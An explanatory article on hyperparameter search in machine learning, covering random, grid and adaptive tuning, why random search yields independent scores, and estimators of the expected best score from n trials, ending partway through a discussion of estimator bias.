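# Hyperparameter search and the comparability of models: independent random trials and adaptive tuning

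## What it means to compare tuned models

Training a machine-learning model adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to fit a body of data. A hyperparameter is a setting that someone must fix before training starts, such as the number of layers in a neural network or the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Cho (2025), in the university lecture notes *Machine Learning*, applies the word to anything a researcher can control to affect learning, including the model's architecture. Scores can change a great deal with these settings, so researchers usually tune each model, searching for good hyperparameters, before they compare it with others. They are then comparing each model together with the tuning it received, and how much they can learn about the models alone depends on how they did the tuning.

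### Configurations, trials and budgets

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. To decide whether a product review is favourable, it gives each word or short phrase a weight and adds the weights up. Yet it had seven hyperparameters in an experiment that Yogatama and colleagues published in 2015, which Franceschi, Donini and colleagues use as the running example in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024). Two set the shortest and longest phrase that counts, up to three words. Three more set how to count a phrase, whether to discard very common words, and which of two penalties on large weights to apply. The last two, the strength of the penalty (from 0.00001 to 100,000) and the precision at which the fitting stops, are continuous.

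A configuration is one choice of values for all the tuned hyperparameters. The search space is the set of values the researcher allows. Here it has 72 combinations of the five discrete choices, each with two continuous settings left to choose, so nobody can try every configuration. A trial trains a model with one configuration and scores it once on data not used in training. For simplicity, a higher score is always better in what follows. Two trials of a neural network with the same configuration can produce different scores, because training usually starts from random parameters and takes the data in a random order.

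The budget is the amount of tuning a researcher allows, counted in trials or in compute, and the two counts can differ widely. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) gave fifty trials each to a logistic regression and to a convolutional neural network, a model that scans text for local patterns. The logistic regression trained in 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, and the network took 39 seconds on a graphics processor. The logistic regression and the network are each a model family, meaning an architecture or training method whose hyperparameters have not been set.

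Tuning can greatly improve a model family's performance. In Yogatama and colleagues' experiment, tuned logistic regression correctly classified 91.56% of a set of electronics reviews, while two convolutional networks, the state of the art at the time, reached 91.58% and 92.22%. Franceschi and colleagues attribute part of this success to the search space, because Yogatama's group tuned the rules for turning text into features, which other researchers had fixed in advance.

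### Why researchers split the data three ways

A model's performance on its own training data is a poor guide for choosing between models. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, gives the example of a straight line fitted to data. The line can never do worse on those data than a constant, even if the data are pure noise, because a line with zero slope is a constant. In the notes' polynomial example, the error on the training data keeps falling as the polynomial gains terms, but the error on fresh data is lowest at the fifth degree. The ninth-degree curve fits the training points closely and predicts badly.

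Researchers therefore hold back a validation set, score every configuration on it and pick the best. This creates a smaller version of the same problem, because some configurations will do well on the validation set partly by luck. Picking the highest score favours the lucky ones, so the winner's validation score tends to overstate how well it will do on new data. The remedy is a separate test set that the researcher uses only once, after making every choice.

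The Edinburgh notes give an example of what happens without that discipline. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, shows a public ranking on one test set during a contest and decides the final ranking on another. One competitor, who knew about overfitting, made small changes in response to the public ranking until he was second. In the final ranking, he finished below one of the baselines that anyone could have used.

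No rule fixes the proportions of the training, validation and test sets. *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting* (2026), a comparison of tuning methods for models that add up many small decision trees, sets aside 20% of each dataset for testing and splits the rest 80 to 20, which gives 64% of the data for training and 16% for validation. Once the search has picked a configuration, the model is retrained on the whole 80% and tested on the remaining 20%.

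### The usual comparison, and how its winner can change

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the field's central practice as "one simple trick", in which researchers split the data, do anything they like with the training set, and rank the models on the test set. According to the essay, rankings have held up well from one image dataset to another even where raw accuracies have not, so the ranking is a benchmark's main result.

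To compare tuned models, a researcher runs some number of trials for each model family, keeps the configuration with the best validation score, evaluates that one model on the test set, and reports one test score per family. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, already called this "standard practice". Papers often omit the number of trials. Dodge and colleagues checked fifty papers from EMNLP 2018, a large conference on language processing. Of these, 92% reported how they had split the data and 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the bounds of the search.

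An invented example shows why the missing number matters. Two model families each receive eight trials, and the table gives validation accuracy in percent.

| Trial | A: score | A: best so far | B: score | B: best so far | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 71 | 55 | 55 | A |
| 2 | 73 | 73 | 68 | 68 | A |
| 3 | 72 | 73 | 62 | 68 | A |
| 4 | 74 | 74 | 72 | 72 | A |
| 5 | 73 | 74 | 60 | 72 | A |
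| 6 | 72 | 74 | 77 | 77 | B |
| 7 | 73 | 74 | 66 | 77 | B |
| 8 | 73 | 74 | 78 | 78 | B |

Family A scores consistently across trials, while family B's scores vary widely. A laboratory that stops after five trials will find A's best score two points ahead, and one that runs eight will find B's best score four points ahead, though both have followed the standard procedure correctly. A laboratory that invented B and gave it eight trials, but gave A only two, could report a lead of five points. The averages over all eight trials favor A, at about 73 to 67, so somebody who can run only one trial should choose A. The result also depends on the order of the trials, which is a matter of luck. If the configuration that scored 78 had come up first, B would have led from the start.

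Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. On a task that sorts film reviews into five grades of sentiment, logistic regression had the higher expected best score with fewer than ten trials, and a convolutional network overtook it with more. After fifty trials, the best validation accuracy was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. The usual report would have ranked the network first and left out that it needs a fair amount of tuning to get there. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, found that tuning also changed the ranking of offline reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn to act from recorded data.

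### How a search picks its configurations

The discussion so far has not depended on how the trials are chosen, which researchers can do in several ways. In grid search, the researcher lists a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. The list of combinations is fixed before the first model trains, so no score can influence it. In random search, she draws each configuration independently from a fixed probability distribution over the search space, called the search distribution. She can stop or continue at any point because every draw uses the same distribution.

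With sixty trials and six hyperparameters, a grid can test only about two values of each hyperparameter, whereas random search tests sixty (*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, 2026). This helps most when only a few hyperparameters matter. Bergstra and Bengio found this to be true for most of the datasets they studied, although the hyperparameters that mattered differed between datasets. A researcher who knew in advance which ones mattered could build a good grid, but researchers seldom know this.

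In manual tuning, the oldest approach, the researcher trains a model, looks at the score, and changes the settings based on experience or a hunch. Two people who see the same score may well change different settings, which makes the result hard to reproduce. Bayesian optimization automates this loop. A program fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to predict how untried configurations would score and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries a configuration with a high predicted score or high uncertainty, adds the new score to its record, and repeats.

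Manual tuning and Bayesian optimization are both forms of adaptive tuning, in which earlier scores shape later choices. Grid search and random search are non-adaptive. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* attributes the long dominance of manual tuning to people's efficiency when only a few trials are possible. Franceschi and colleagues report that methods such as Bayesian optimization typically need far fewer trials than grid or random search to find a satisfactory configuration. One of their examples is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, whose win rate in games against itself rose from 50% to 66.5% after Bayesian optimization of its hyperparameters. Learning from earlier trials is sensible for somebody who wants one good model, but it creates a difficulty for somebody who wants to use the trials as evidence about a model family.

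### Independent draws, and a player who chooses the next die

Observations are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., if none affects another and all come from the same probability distribution. Repeated rolls of one die are the textbook example. A bag containing a four-sided die and a twenty-sided die is a closer analogy to tuning.

Ann reaches into the bag without looking, rolls whichever die she finds, writes down the number and puts the die back. The four-sided die averages 2.5 and the twenty-sided die 10.5, so her first roll and her fiftieth both have an expected value of 6.5, and no roll affects the next. Her rolls are i.i.d. even though she uses two different dice, because she picks a die the same way every time.

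Bob also picks his first die without knowing which it is, but he chooses his next die after seeing his last roll. If he rolls more than four, he must be holding the twenty-sided die, and he keeps it. If he rolls four or less, he switches to the other die. His first roll averages 6.5, like Ann's. His second averages 9.7, because by then he has the twenty-sided die nine times in ten, so his rolls are not identically distributed. They are not independent either, because his second roll averages 10.5 after a first roll above four and about 9.2 after a lower one.

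Bob is the better player, but his record is harder to interpret. The average of Ann's rolls estimates the average roll of a die drawn at random from the bag. Anyone can shuffle her rolls, or split a hundred of them into ten groups of ten, and each group will be a fair example of a ten-roll game. If Bob played his two-roll game many times and pooled all the rolls, the average would be about 8.1, which is not the average of the bag or of either die. Rolls eleven to twenty of one of his long games also can't be treated as a short game, because he already knew a good deal about the dice when he made them.

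Carol decides beforehand to roll the four-sided die once and the twenty-sided die once. Her rolls are independent but come from different distributions, so if she loses the second number, she can't replace it with the first. A researcher using grid search is in the same position. Bergstra and Bengio point out that random search can continue when some machines in a cluster fail, because the researcher can ignore the failed trials or add new ones, and that a grid does not allow this.

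In tuning, the die corresponds to a configuration and the number rolled to its score. Ann is doing random search, and Bob is doing what a careful engineer or a Bayesian optimizer does. Cho draws the same line between independent configurations and "a series of correlated hyperparameter configurations". If the eight scores of family B in the table came from random search, their order is an accident. The 78 could as easily have come first, and it makes sense to ask what the best of any three would be on average. If they came from Bayesian optimization, the program may have tried the configuration that scored 77 at trial six only because of the 72 at trial four, and a reshuffled column would describe a search that the program might never have carried out. The scores are the same in both cases. Which summaries of them (an average, a margin of error, or a curve of the best score to expect from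 each budget) are valid under each kind of search?

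## Why randomly sampled configurations give independent scores

Under random search, a model family's scores are independent draws from one probability distribution. This holds for any model and any set of hyperparameters because of how each trial produces its score.

### From a random configuration to a random score

A researcher running random search first specifies a search distribution. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, did this for DeBERTaV3, a language model they trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They drew the batch size, which is the number of examples in each training step, uniformly from 16 to 64, and the number of passes over the data uniformly from 1 to 4. They drew the learning rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.000001 to 0.001, so that each tenfold range had the same probability. They also drew two other hyperparameters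 uniformly, each from its own range.

In each trial, the researcher draws a configuration X from the search distribution without regard to any other trial. She also draws a random seed S, which determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. She then trains the model on the training set and scores it on the validation set. Given the data, X and S determine the score Y, so Y = h(X, S) for some function h. Nobody can write down a formula for h, but it is the same function in every trial.

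The pairs (X, S) are independent, and each score depends only on its own pair, so the scores are independent too. The pairs also share one distribution, and the same function turns each pair into a score, so the scores share one distribution, called the score distribution. F(y) denotes the probability that a single trial scores y or less.

The argument assumes nothing about h. The score may vary smoothly with the learning rate or collapse at some threshold. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) mentions earlier work that found fractal-like structure at the boundary between settings where training succeeds and settings where it fails. Random search over such a region still gives i.i.d. scores, because the shape of the surface affects only F.

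Scores also remain independent when some configurations are noisier than others. The same group retrained eight configurations of an image classifier, ranging from the best to the worst, 128 times each with different seeds. The scores of the worst configurations varied most, while the error rates of the better ones had a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points. Because each trial draws its configuration anew, F already includes this difference in noise. Using one seed for every trial also gives independent scores, but they describe the model family only under that seed.

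### What independence permits

A researcher can shuffle, split or add to the scores of a random search. Bergstra and Bengio ran 256 random trials on one dataset and treated them as 32 separate searches of eight trials each, to measure how much the best score of eight varies from one search to the next. They also point out that if someone is trying to reproduce a result on that dataset and the first four random trials all score below 70%, the problem is probably something other than the hyperparameters.

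Two laboratories can pool their trials if they used the same search distribution, training procedure and data split. Suppose one ran 60 trials and the other 20. Ignoring ties, each of the 80 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the first laboratory has the best model with probability 60/80, or 3/4, for any score distribution F. This probability measures the advantage of a larger search budget when both laboratories use the same model family.

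Researchers may also select trials by their configurations. Bergstra and Bengio ran 256 trials, 71 of which used no preprocessing of the data, and analysed those 71 as a random search over a smaller space. This was valid because they selected the trials by configuration alone, whereas selecting them by score would have distorted the sample.

Scores that are independent within one model's search may still depend on another model's scores. Lourie and his co-authors trained DeBERTaV3 and its predecessor DeBERTa with the same 1,024 random configurations. Each model's scores are i.i.d., but the two scores for one configuration are paired, and a very bad learning rate will probably lower both. For studying a single hyperparameter, Bergstra and Bengio recommend this kind of pairing, with one random set of values drawn for all the other hyperparameters and reused for every value of the one being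 studied.

### Fifty-nine trials

Let q be the score that only 5% of trials exceed, so that F(q) = 0.95. One trial scores q or less with probability 0.95, and because the trials are independent, all n trials do so with probability 0.95^n. The chance of missing the best 5% is still about 36% after 20 trials and first falls below 5% at 59 trials, where 0.95^59 is about 0.049. For the best 1%, the same calculation gives 299 trials. In general, the best of n trials scores y or less with probability F(y)^n.

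Random search has no natural end, as *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) notes, so it needs a budget, and this formula is one way to choose it. The formula does not depend on the number of hyperparameters, so it gives 59 trials whether there are two hyperparameters or twenty.

However, the guarantee concerns only rank, so a configuration in the best 5% of the search distribution may still score far from the best possible, especially if the search space is wide and most of it is useless. Bergstra and Bengio's datasets differed greatly in this respect. On plain handwritten digits, four or eight random trials often did as well as much larger searches, which suggests that good settings made up between an eighth and a quarter of the space. On rotated digits over photographic backgrounds, the best score from 32 trials still varied considerably from one search to another.

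### Bergstra and Bengio's case against the grid

Random search tests more values of each hyperparameter than a grid of the same size. Bergstra and Bengio argue that this helps because the score usually has a low effective dimension, that is, it depends mainly on a few hyperparameters. Each irrelevant hyperparameter multiplies the size of the grid, but random search covers the relevant ones as well as if it had searched only those.

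Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with the grid search in a 2007 study by Larochelle and colleagues, who had tuned neural networks on eight image-classification datasets, using about 100 trials for each. Random search over the same seven hyperparameters matched or beat the grid with eight trials. Bergstra and Bengio then enlarged the space with several ways to preprocess the images, many of them harmful. Random search now needed 32 trials to beat the grid consistently, but with 64 or more it found better models than the smaller space had yielded.

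They also fitted a statistical model to the trials on each dataset to estimate how sharply the score responded to each hyperparameter. Between one and four hyperparameters mattered, depending on the dataset, and the learning rate was always among them. Datasets with one or two hyperparameters that mattered were the easiest to tune, some of them reasonably well with two random trials, while those with three or four consistently needed at least eight. A grid with four values for each of four relevant hyperparameters takes 256 trials.

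Random search did less well on deep belief networks, an older kind of multi-layer model with up to 32 hyperparameters in this experiment. Larochelle's group had tuned them by combining manual and grid search, with an average of 41 trials per dataset. Bergstra and Bengio ran 128 random trials on each dataset and found a better model on one, an equally good one on four, and a worse one on three. The human tuners learned from each round, and on those last three datasets this helped more than running over three times as many random trials.

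According to Bergstra and Bengio, the practical advantages of independent trials include being able to stop the search at any time and to ignore failed trials. Both advantages hold only under conditions that are easy to violate.

### Searches that ignore scores but spread their points

A search can ignore its scores and still pick configurations that depend on one another. Dodge, Jamieson and Smith (2017), in *Open Loop Hyperparameter Optimization and Determinantal Point Processes*, call a search open-loop, meaning non-adaptive, if each new configuration depends at most on the earlier configurations, and closed-loop if it also depends on their scores. Ignoring the scores is enough to allow trials to run in parallel, and Google's *Quasi-random search* notes that the number running at once makes no statistical difference to a non-adaptive search. Shuffling, subsampling and the 0.95^n calculation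 also require the configurations to be independent of one another.

Grid search is open-loop, but its points depend on one another because together they must fill the grid. The Sobol sequence is a fixed list of points designed to spread evenly through a space. With three hyperparameters, cutting each range in half divides the space into eight boxes, and eight Sobol points land in eight different boxes. Eight independent draws would do that about once in 400 attempts.

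A determinantal point process samples configurations at random but is more likely to draw dissimilar ones together. The probability of each set is proportional to the determinant of the matrix of its pairwise similarities. For two configurations with similarity s, between 0 and 1, that determinant is 1 − s², so an identical pair has probability zero and a very dissimilar pair has a weight close to 1.

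These evenly spaced designs cover the search space better. Dodge and his co-authors measure coverage by dispersion, the radius of the largest ball in the search space that contains no trial. A small dispersion guarantees that some trial is close to the best configuration, and its score will also be close if the score changes continuously there. For k trials and d hyperparameters, the best possible dispersion shrinks in proportion to k^(−1/d), while the dispersion of independent uniform draws shrinks like (ln k / k)^(1/d). Leaving constants aside, independent draws therefore have a dispersion larger by a factor of (ln k)^(1/d). With 64 trials, the factor is about 4 for one hyperparameter and 1.3 for six, so even spacing helps less as the number of hyperparameters grows.

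The measured gains from evenly spread sequences over random search are mostly modest. Bergstra and Bengio simulated a search for a hidden target that filled 1% of the space. The Sobol sequence consistently beat random search by a few percentage points, most clearly between 100 and 300 trials. *Critical Hyper-Parameters* (Bousquet, Gelly and colleagues, 2017) compared random search with a related sequence on language models and image classifiers. The sequence usually won, though on the image task it failed with fewer than five trials.

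Dodge and colleagues reported a larger advantage for determinantal sampling over uniform random search when they tuned a text classifier with 20 trials and repeated the search 50 times. The advantage was largest when most of the learning-rate range gave accuracy no better than chance. On another search space, the Bayesian optimization package Spearmint reached 82.76% accuracy and determinantal sampling reached 82.61%, but Spearmint took more than ten times as long on average to find its best model.

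Bousquet's group had already proved a limited theoretical result in favour of evenly spread sequences when Franceschi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of none. With enough points, some of these sequences are certain to place a trial within any chosen distance of the best configuration, whereas random search has no such guarantee. But the group could not show a better rate for a typical run, and it constructed artificial surfaces on which the sequences do worse than random search.

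Evenly spaced points can find good settings more or less reliably than independent draws. Suppose one hyperparameter ranges from 0 to 1 and good settings fill a quarter of the range. Four independent draws all miss them with probability 0.75^4, or about 32%, wherever the good settings lie. If the search instead uses four equally spaced points, all shifted by the same random amount and wrapped around at the end of the range, the chance of missing depends on where the good settings lie. If they form one unbroken stretch, one of the four points always lands in it. If they form four equally short stretches exactly a quarter apart, either all four points land in good settings or none do, and the search fails 75% of the time. Each shifted point is uniformly distributed, so each score taken alone still follows F. But the chance that all four miss can be anywhere from 0 to 75% depending on the surface,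 so the formula for independent draws no longer applies.

| Design | What the next configuration depends on | Does each score, taken alone, follow F? | Is a random subset a smaller search of the same kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Grid | A fixed list | No | No |
| Sobol sequence, randomly shifted | Its place in the sequence and the shared shift | Yes | No |
| Determinantal point process | Earlier configurations | No, it favours the edges of the space | No |
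| Bayesian optimization | Earlier configurations and scores | No | No |

Bergstra and Bengio considered it inappropriate to split a search over an evenly spread sequence into smaller searches, the way they had split their 256 random trials, because the trials are not i.i.d. They also warned that leaving out a single point could do more damage than in random search. A researcher who wants both even coverage and simple statistics can repeat the whole design with a new random shift each time. The repetitions are independent, but each one supplies only one observation of the best score.

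### How a random search loses its independence

Many searches begin as random search but stop being random partway through, usually because the search space changes. For example, a researcher runs thirty trials, sees that the good ones have low learning rates, narrows the range and runs thirty more. This is sensible tuning, and Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* recommends updating the search space continually as understanding grows. But the sixty scores are not one sample, because the two halves come from different distributions and the first thirty scores determined the second distribution. She can analyse the last thirty alone as a random search of the final space if she reports the first thirty as part of the tuning effort. She should not add back the early trials that fall inside the new range, because she chose that range for their good scores.

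The effect of crashes on the scores is harder to notice. If a machine loses power, the failure has nothing to do with the configuration, and dropping the trial is harmless. But a large model may run out of memory, or a high learning rate may make training diverge. Dropping those trials restricts the scores to configurations that survive, which changes their distribution. Suppose that 30% of draws crash. The best 5% of the survivors are then only 3.5% of all draws, so 59 attempts have about an 88% chance of including one of them, instead of 95%. Counting each such crash as a trial with the worst possible score fixes this.

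Time limits cause a similar problem. The DeBERTa training runs by Lourie's group averaged about five hours but ranged from under two to over eleven. An eight-hour limit on each job would have removed the slow configurations, probably those with the most passes over the data. Stopping the whole search at a deadline and discarding unfinished trials also favours quick configurations. A researcher can avoid this by letting every trial finish once it has started.

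Stopping when the result looks good is a subtler error, because every configuration is still a proper random draw and only the number of trials depends on the scores. A researcher who stops at the first score in the best 5% of F needs 20 trials on average, and her last trial is always a success. If she estimates how common such scores are from the fraction of successes in her trials, her estimate will average about 16%, roughly three times the true rate. Stopping is therefore safe only if the decision to stop doesn't depend on the scores, as when a grant of computer time runs out.

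Some methods stop individual trials early to save compute. Hyperband trains random configurations for a short time and continues only with the most promising. Whether a configuration gets its full training then depends on how well the others did, so the scores are no longer independent. Lourie and colleagues note that independence can be restored simply by fixing the stopping thresholds before the search begins, so that no trial affects whether another continues.

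Even a careful design can produce scores that are independent but not identically distributed. In their 2025 paper, Lourie and colleagues suggest dividing trials evenly among the values of a discrete hyperparameter when it has only a few, such as giving half the trials to each of two optimizers. The scores are still independent, but they come from two distributions, and removing a few at random may leave the optimizers with unequal numbers of trials.

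### One data split for all trials

The function h includes the data. Every trial uses the same training and validation sets, so F describes the model family on that split, and the scores are independent given the split.

Suppose Ann picked her bag of dice from a shelf where some bags have better dice than others. Her rolls are still i.i.d. given the bag. But to somebody who doesn't know which bag she picked, a high first roll suggests a good bag and so makes a high second roll more likely. Ann could learn a lot about her own bag from a thousand rolls, but she still wouldn't know how it compares with the others on the shelf.

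A high score may come from a good configuration or from an easy validation set, and an easy set will tend to raise the other trials' scores too. Laboratories that split the data differently therefore draw from different score distributions and cannot simply pool their trials. Giving each trial its own random split of one pool of data would still leave some dependence, because the trials would share the pool. One of Bergstra and Bengio's datasets had a validation set of only 200 images. If those images happened to be easy, all 256 trials would have looked better than they should, and further trials on the same images could not have revealed it.

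## Estimating the best score expected from n trials

If a researcher runs thirty random trials and then thirty more, the two sets will probably have different best scores. Because the scores are i.i.d., she can use the first thirty to estimate the average best score for a search of any length up to thirty. These averages form a tuning curve when plotted against the number of trials. In 2019, Dodge and colleagues urged researchers to publish this curve, which they called expected validation performance, along with the usual single best score.

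### The distribution of the best score

The n trials have scores Y₁ to Yₙ, and F(y) is, as before, the probability that a single trial scores y or less. The best of these scores is y or less exactly when all n are.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| P(best of n ≤ y) = P(Y₁ ≤ y and … and Yₙ ≤ y) | Definition of a maximum |
| = P(Y₁ ≤ y) × … × P(Yₙ ≤ y) | **The scores are independent** |
| = F(y)^n | **The scores all have the same distribution** |

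The dice players from the first section illustrate both conditions. Ann draws a die at random for every roll, so each roll is four or less with probability 0.6, and her first two rolls are both four or less with probability 0.6² = 0.36. Carol rolls the four-sided die once and the twenty-sided die once. Her rolls are independent, so the second line of the table holds and gives 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The third line fails because the two dice have different distributions, so there is no single F to raise to a power. Bob switches dice after a low roll, so his rolls are not independent and the second line fails. His first roll is four or less with probability 0.6 and his second with probability 0.28. These multiply to 0.168, but the probability that both rolls are four or less is 0.2.

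The probability that the best score is exactly y is F(y)^n, the probability that it is y or less, minus the probability that it is below y. The expected best score is the sum of each possible score times its probability. For two rolls of a six-sided die, the higher roll is a six with probability 1 − (5/6)², or 11/36, and averages about 4.5, compared with 3.5 for one roll.

### Two estimators, worked by hand

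Nobody knows F for a real model family, so a researcher has to estimate it from the trials she has run. Suppose she has run B trials, and let y(i) be the i-th smallest score, so that y(1) is the worst and y(B) the best. Dodge and colleagues replaced F(y) with the fraction of the B scores that are y or less. At y(i) that fraction is i/B, which gives the plug-in estimator:

V(n) = sum over i of y(i) × [(i/B)^n − ((i − 1)/B)^n]

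The bracket is the weight on the i-th smallest score, y(i). It equals the chance that y(i) is the highest of n scores drawn at random, with replacement, from the B observed scores. Some earlier researchers simulated these draws thousands of times, a procedure known as the bootstrap. The formula gives the exact average that the simulation approaches, so it removes the error from resampling, but not the error from having only B trials.

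Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proposed drawing the slips without putting them back:

U(n) = sum over i of y(i) × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. For y(i) to be the highest of n different slips, the other n − 1 must come from the i − 1 slips below it. The estimator is therefore the average of the best scores in every possible set of n different trials. Each set is a random search of n trials, so the expected value of its best score is the quantity being estimated. The average over all the sets has the same expected value, so the estimator is unbiased. Statisticians call this kind of average a U-statistic, and the version that allows repeats a V-statistic.

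If five trials score 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.82, the plug-in estimator for n = 2 gives 0.80 a weight of (4/5)² − (3/5)², or 0.28. The unbiased estimator gives it a weight of 0.30, because 0.80 is the higher score in three of the ten possible pairs of trials.

| Score | Plug-in weight, n = 2 | Unbiased weight, n = 2 | Plug-in weight, n = 5 | Unbiased weight, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0 |
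| 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0675 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.2499 | 0 |
| 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.6723 | 1 |
| **Estimated best score** | **0.777** | **0.788** | **0.809** | **0.820** |

Both estimators give the average, 0.734, for n = 1. For n = 5, there is only one set of five different trials, so the unbiased estimate is the best score.

The same calculation applies to the invented families A and B from the first section, if their eight scores came from random search. In the order the trials ran, B overtook A at the sixth trial. The expected best score from two trials, averaged over every possible pair, is 73.1 for A and 72.2 for B. With three trials, B leads by 74.7 to 73.4. With the plug-in estimator, B also overtakes A at three trials, though both families' values are slightly lower.

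The 2019 paper uses the same weights to derive a standard deviation, which estimates how much the best score would vary from one search to another. For the five scores above, it is 0.079 with one trial and 0.022 with five. It does not measure how far the curve itself may be from the truth, which requires a confidence band.

The 2019 paper's formula estimates F from only the first n scores, so readers who implement it as written would leave the other trials unused. Tang and colleagues checked the published code, found that it uses all B scores, and attributed the difference to a notation error.

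### Why the plug-in estimate is lower

The plug-in estimator can draw the same trial twice, and the repeat can't raise the best score. With five trials and n = 2, a fifth of the possible pairs are repeats. The best score averages 0.734 over these pairs and 0.788 over pairs of different trials, so the estimate is 0.2 × 0.734 + 0.8 × 0.788 = 0.777.

Repeats become more common as n approaches B. Five draws with replacement from five trials include only 3.4 different trials on average, and they miss the best one about a third of the time. With fifty trials, five draws include 4.8 different ones on average, so there are few repeats, but fifty draws include only about 32.

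Tang and colleagues proved this. Consider the k lowest of the B scores. With replacement, the chance that all n draws come from these k is (k/B)^n. Without replacement, it is k/B × (k − 1)/(B − 1) × …, where every factor after the first is smaller than k/B. The plug-in estimator draws with replacement, so at every cut-off it puts more weight on the scores below. For n of two or more, the plug-in estimate is therefore lower than the unbiased one in every sample, unless all the scores are equal. Because the unbiased estimate is right on average, the plug-in estimate is too low on average. With n fixed, this bias shrinks to zero as B grows.

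### Why both estimators stop at the last trial

The unbiased estimator is undefined for n = 6 if only five trials exist, because it requires choosing six different trials from five. The plug-in formula still returns a number, but that number cannot exceed the best score observed. In the example, the formula puts 99% of its weight on 0.82 when n = 20, and the curve flattens out just below that score whatever further trials would find. The flat end therefore does not show that tuning is complete. Dodge and colleagues warned in 2019 that their curve would appear to level off, and they made no claims beyond B trials.

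Suppose 2% of the configurations in a search space score 0.95. Five random trials miss all of them 90% of the time, and a hundred trials find at least one 87% of the time. A researcher who has run five trials with a maximum score of 0.82 therefore can't tell whether a hundred trials would reach 0.95.

A similar problem arises in testing language models that write code, where researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes its tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, this is the expected best score of k trials. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) proved in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists from fewer than k attempts. If each attempt passes with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, a polynomial of degree k in p. The expected value of any estimate made from B attempts is a polynomial of degree at most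 B, so it cannot equal pass@k for every p when k is larger than B. Pass or fail is a special case of a score, so the result also rules out a general unbiased estimate of a tuning curve beyond the number of trials run. Extending the curve further requires an assumption about the shape of F near its top, such as the one Lourie and colleagues made in 2025.

### The 2019 experiments

Dodge and colleagues drew tuning curves for four comparisons to show how the curves work. They used the plug-in estimator for all four and reported only validation scores.

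In the first, the comparison of film-review classifiers described earlier, the convolutional network overtook logistic regression after about ten trials. The network's search space covered the size and number of its filters, the learning rate, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The network needed about 16 trials to reach an expected accuracy of 39.5%. Logistic regression's scores varied less at every budget.

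The network's lead after fifty trials is fragile because it amounts to only about eight of the 1,101 validation reviews. Comparing models at the same number of trials also favours the network, since each of its training runs took 25 times as long.

In their second experiment, Dodge and colleagues measured the budget in time and compared three ways for a classifier of film reviews to represent words. GloVe gives each word one fixed list of numbers, while ELMo is a pretrained language model that computes a word's representation from the sentence around it. The three options were GloVe alone, GloVe with ELMo's parameters frozen, and GloVe with ELMo fine-tuned, meaning that its parameters continued to change during training. Each option had fifty trials.

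| Option | Time per training run | Best validation accuracy | Highest expected score when the budget is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe alone | 27 minutes | 87.6% | Under 2 hours |
| Frozen ELMo | 1.9 hours | 91.4% | About 6 hours to 1 day |
| Fine-tuned ELMo | 4.5 hours | 92.2% | Larger, such as 10 days |

Earlier work had recommended freezing ELMo, but the curves confirmed this only for the middle range of budgets. The result for the largest budgets is weaker than it looks, because the fifty runs with frozen ELMo add up to only roughly four days. At ten days the data cover only the fine-tuned model, and more trials might have raised the frozen model's score.

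In the other two experiments, Dodge and colleagues estimated how many random trials a model family would need before its expected best score matched the score in the paper that introduced it. SciTail is a dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another, built from science questions. The 2018 paper that introduced it compared four models and concluded that its own, a graph-based model called DGEM, was the best. Dodge's group ran 100 random trials for each. A simple baseline that measures word overlap needed two trials to match its published score, and DGEM needed twenty. With larger budgets, all four models improved substantially on their published scores, and which model led depended on the budget. After 100 trials, DGEM's best validation accuracy was 81.2%, the same as the word-overlap baseline's, while the two other neural models reached 82.7% and 82.8%.

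This is good evidence that the original ranking depended on tuning, but it does not establish the correct ranking. The SciTail paper did not describe its hyperparameter search, so Dodge's group chose wide ranges around the settings in the public code. They acknowledged that other ranges could have given better or worse results.

The last experiment used BiDAF, a model that answers questions by finding the answer in a passage of text. Dodge and colleagues ran 128 random trials on SQuAD, a standard dataset for this task. The expected best score matched the published one after about 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor. The original paper had reported no tuning budget, and they suspected that its authors had tuned by hand, using their experience. The 18 days is therefore an estimate of how long random search takes to reproduce the result, and is little guide to how long the original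 tuning took. The estimate is also somewhat too high, because the plug-in curve lies below the unbiased curve, which would have reached the published score in fewer trials.

### Whether the bias matters

Tang and colleagues tested the practical effect of the bias on a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain neural network, and an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. Both classified news articles. They ran 145 random trials of the MLP and 152 of the LSTM and scored each by F1, which balances false alarms against misses. They then smoothed each set of scores into a distribution and treated it as the truth, so they could simulate thousands of searches and compare the estimates with a known answer.

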